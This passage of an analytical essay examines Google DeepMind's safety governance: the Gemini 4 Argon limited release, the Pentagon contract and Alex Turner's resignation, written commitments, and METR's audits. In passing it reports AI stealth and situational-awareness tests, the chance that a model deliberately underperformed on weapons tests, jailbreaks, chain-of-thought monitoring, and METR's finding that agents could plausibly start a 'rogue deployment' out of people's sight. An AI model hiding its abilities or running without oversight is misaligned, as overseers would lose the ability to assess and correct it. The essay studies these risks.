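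In tests for misalignment risk, the model passed 3 of 11 on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth. Google's researchers have argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm in the ways they considered most important. By that standard the scores are reassuring, but Google had no explicit criteria at the time for how much misalignment risk to accept.

Google had been slower to publish results for an earlier model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, though a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the transparency promises it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul.

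### The limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were selected cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026).

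Attackers can also use a model that finds such flaws, but early access lets defenders repair some of them first. The head start ended on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting access. The case therefore shows that Google will delay a public release by about two weeks, which is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling one.

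A footnote in the FSF allows Google to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. That doesn't mean Google skipped the assessment for Argon. But it would be hard to judge whether the early release qualified as low-risk, because the defenders received a model with strong hacking abilities and without the usual guardrails. The release's safety depended on how well Google had vetted the defenders and protected their access.

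In its October safety report on Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. This is directly relevant to the acceleration CCL, which a model reaches only when overall progress speeds up. Google also found that some parts of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved, which suggests that the automation CCL deserves close attention in later models.

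The report also covers the possibility that a model deliberately underperformed in the weapons tests. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a low score does not show that it is safe. Google assessed the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons by examining how much dangerous use they covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

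Kavukcuoglu, who oversees Gemini's development, signed both announcements of the model. Dragan and Popa wrote the accompanying safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). These signatures don't show who approved the release, or whether anyone on the AGI safety team wanted the restricted period to last longer.

### The Responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In the month it announced Argon, Google moved the AI Responsibility team out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the department that handles its lobbying. The move affected these testers but not the AGI safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff were worried about the change.

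In April 2024, Google CEO Sundar Pichai moved responsible-AI staff from Google Research into DeepMind so that they would be closer to the developers building the models. This is still a good reason to keep them there, because people who work near the developers hear about changes early and can more easily get a busy engineer's attention.

The move may also make it easier for testers to give the head of Gemini development bad news, since they don't report to him. But they still aren't independent, because Global Affairs has its own reason to want good news. Part of its job is to persuade governments that Google can be trusted.

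The move also changes who can settle a dispute between the testers and Gemini's developers. When both groups worked in DeepMind, its chief executive could do so. Now Pichai is probably the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both.

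## Whether a safety team inside a company can check commercial pressure

Google is under pressure to move fast. When Hassabis handed over daily operations in August 2026, Pichai said that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios. The AGI safety team lacks the strongest check on that pressure, the power to stop a launch, but it has weaker ones. It can try to get a launch delayed, have the product changed or give executives information that alters their decision. Its members can also resign publicly, which deprives the company of talent and damages its reputation.

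A safety team can delay or change a company's plans, or inform its decisions, only if an executive is willing to listen. Team members can resign without an executive's cooperation, but they usually do so after the decision has been made, so the threat of resignation puts more pressure on executives than resignation itself.

### Arguments for and against working inside

Shah's case for working inside a company starts with the claim, which he made to 80,000 Hours, that people need to know many facts on the ground to choose the right safety measures, or even the right things to check. Members of the safety team learn such facts in their daily work. But this is an argument for access, which a company can also give to outsiders, as Shah would like.

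Employees also have their colleagues' trust. Engineers are more likely to share bad news with a team that is trying to help them than with one that can punish them. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, sees a drawback to this closeness, because people with a say in the company's decisions also own shares in it, have friends among the people they would have to oppose, and have a self-image tied to working there.

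Shah thinks the team can manage without a veto because leaders want good information. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. He recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they all named some improvement in what models could do, such as the release of GPT-4. So people at DeepMind do respond to evidence, but the evidence that changed their minds was a competitor's public product, which they would have seen without a safety team.

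The main argument against relying on an inside team is that its employer can overrule it. The employer also sets the team's budget, and Shah said in December 2025 that "we are hiring quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. The best reply is that even a modest team at Google can use computing power and unreleased models that few nonprofits could get.

A company may also look responsible because it employs respected safety researchers, whether or not it takes their advice. Shah dislikes safety work done for show. He told 80,000 Hours that he refuses requests to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to people worried about existential risk, and that he wants outsiders to judge companies on work that makes AI safer. That is a good standard, but outsiders can apply it only if they can tell which work makes AI safer.

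### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government use. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

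Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. In 2018 a staff revolt had persuaded Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. This time Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position. She added that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists after Maven, which made it harder to organise.

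Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he didn't expect Google to care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought it might give way to one person it could hardly replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Dean then publicly signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times reported that some officials became warier of relying on Google because its employees had taken part in the brief.

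Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer that included contract language and a plan for a seven-person review body. The chief scientist would choose its members, and two seats would go to Google's cloud business. The body would be advisory, though it could delay a contract by up to ten days. If executives overruled it, Google would have to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to people who worked for them, and Turner never received an assessment. Later that month Google signed the deal without announcing it internally. Turner found out from a Signal group and resigned. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned over the Pentagon contracts.

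Military contracts are outside the AGI safety team's remit, and Turner was raising a moral objection, not reporting a dangerous test result, so this episode did not test the team's usual work. The government had also just punished a competitor for refusing, so the pressure on Google wasn't purely commercial. Executives would have more reason to heed a warning that Gemini was misaligned, because a misaligned model could damage Google itself.

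Even so, the case exposes a weakness in Shah's argument. Hundreds of employees had told Pichai what they objected to, so more information was unlikely to change the outcome. Senior managers had also assured Turner that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would never accept "all lawful use" terms. These managers were wrong, even though they were closer to the decision than he was. If people who know the executives can misjudge them this badly, the safety team's trust in those executives is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure.

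Turner argues that the deal also matters for misalignment. Google's case that a future model is safe would probably rely on people monitoring its chain of thought. He expects the military to run Gemini on computers cut off from Google, where by default nobody with the right training would do this monitoring. He is partly guessing, since he doesn't know how the system is set up. But if he is right, a contract outside the team's remit could remove a safeguard that the team relies on.

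Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, and concludes that its ethics review can sometimes block a project. But he argues that while reviewers can reject an obvious weapon, they can't weigh the harms of a deal that allows any lawful use when Google won't know what the uses are. Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed this as honouring the pledge, but noted that no public information linked the departure to the deal.

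### DeepMind's bid for autonomy and OpenAI's lost team

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence from Google, and that Google had ended the talks. According to Turner, Hassabis afterwards came to prefer mutual trust and a say in decisions. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

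He may be right about boards, but an executive faces the same pressure when it matters most, usually with less scrutiny. An executive's influence also depends on who holds the job. Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu can't simply inherit whatever understanding Hassabis had with Pichai, whereas a legal structure could have survived the change of leader.

OpenAI's experience shows how a safety team can fail without being overruled on a launch. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

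Leike's resignation from OpenAI alerted the public to the Superalignment team's shortage of compute, which outsiders would have found hard to detect, but OpenAI still disbanded the team. Google DeepMind's safety team has lasted much longer, and some of its work has reached Gemini. But it could also come to depend on compute if, as Shah expects, AI systems take over much of the alignment research.

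### Can a written promise bind a company?

Outsiders who don't want to depend on a company's goodwill often ask it for commitments. Shah thinks this is a mistake, partly because opinions about safety change. He told 80,000 Hours that a few years ago many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. The prevailing view is now closer to the opposite, partly because of worries that such texts might teach a model to play a malicious AI. A company that had promised to include them would have committed itself to a bad policy.

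Shah's larger objection is that the promises don't work, because a company can get out of one if it wants to. His example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The first version repeatedly used the word "commit", and later versions weakened much of that language. Shah approved of the changes because he thought the original wording was too strong. After the interview, Anthropic released a third version that mostly dropped "commitment".

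Shah finds Google's statements easier to trust because the company is "very paranoid" about promising anything. Critics called the first Frontier Safety Framework weak and complained that it never used the word "commit", but Shah thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do.

Wiblin objected that Shah naturally wants flexibility because he trusts himself and his colleagues, but outsiders either don't trust them or don't know whether they should. A promise can help a company resist later temptation and reassure competitors enough to slow a race. It also gives campaigners something definite to ask for, since it is hard to campaign for a company to do whatever turns out to be right.

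Shah's argument also weakens the case for relying on his own team. If Google can abandon a published promise, it can ignore private advice even more easily, and nobody outside would know. A published promise has some value even when a company breaks it, because people can see the change. Google's AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms until February 2025, when Google removed that pledge and its critics could compare the two versions.

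Promises also differ in strength. Shah was mostly thinking of commitments that a company announces in a blog post. Anthropic's limits on military use were terms of an existing contract, and the company kept to them even when the Pentagon threatened its business. The contract gave Anthropic firm terms to defend, but its leaders still had to be willing to lose business over them.

Wiblin suggested a narrower commitment to give access to any outside auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah liked this better but still saw ways it could backfire. Tests for help with weapons of mass destruction involve dangerous information, and many outside evaluators probably protect it less well than Google does. Details of how a company trains its models could also leak to competitors if the company shares them. Shah would prefer to judge companies by what they do.

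### Audits, scorecards and supervision

Shah's preferred outside check is a third-party audit, in which specialists would get reasonable access to a company, study it at length and publish their findings, probably with some redactions. These auditors could know enough to make nuanced judgements without sharing the biases of its employees.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something close to this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they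 analysed the benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the audit, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

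METR could also disagree with the company in public, which an employee can rarely do without risking their job. It reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out in November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered, which is too late to stop a launch, though an audit that slow can still correct a company's account of the risk.

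Google has allowed a less extensive examination. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it took part in a pilot study of misalignment risk with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also received private information about how the companies used the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

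Google has given outsiders access that it would have been unlikely to give if it saw them only as adversaries. But METR is not publicly known to have studied Google's research as deeply as it studied Anthropic's. Such a study could check Google's October finding that AI was not yet significantly accelerating its research.

Shah favours expert scorecards where companies won't admit auditors. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman grades companies' efforts to prevent catastrophes after reading their policies and safety reports closely. Shah hoped that companies might one day compete to top such a ranking and advertise themselves as the safest. But when he spoke, Stein-Perlman was working on the scorecard alone, perhaps half-time, and Shah wasn't sure it was useful yet. Companies that publish little are also hard to grade, because a scorecard is limited to what its author can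 find out.

Wiblin compared the ideal arrangement to the supervision of banks. Most voters can't judge whether a bank is sound, but they want to avoid a financial crisis, so governments pay experts at central banks to watch banks' books and talk to the banks constantly. Shah said this was "almost exactly the kind of model" he wanted. But AI auditors lack the legal powers that bank supervisors have, and METR depends on a company's permission to enter and to publish.

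On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Google and five other companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company will "aim to have" an independent committee of its board review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

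Google could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who sees very little. The agreement would help the AGI safety team more if the auditor could interview its members in private, ask whether executives had overruled them, and publish the answer.
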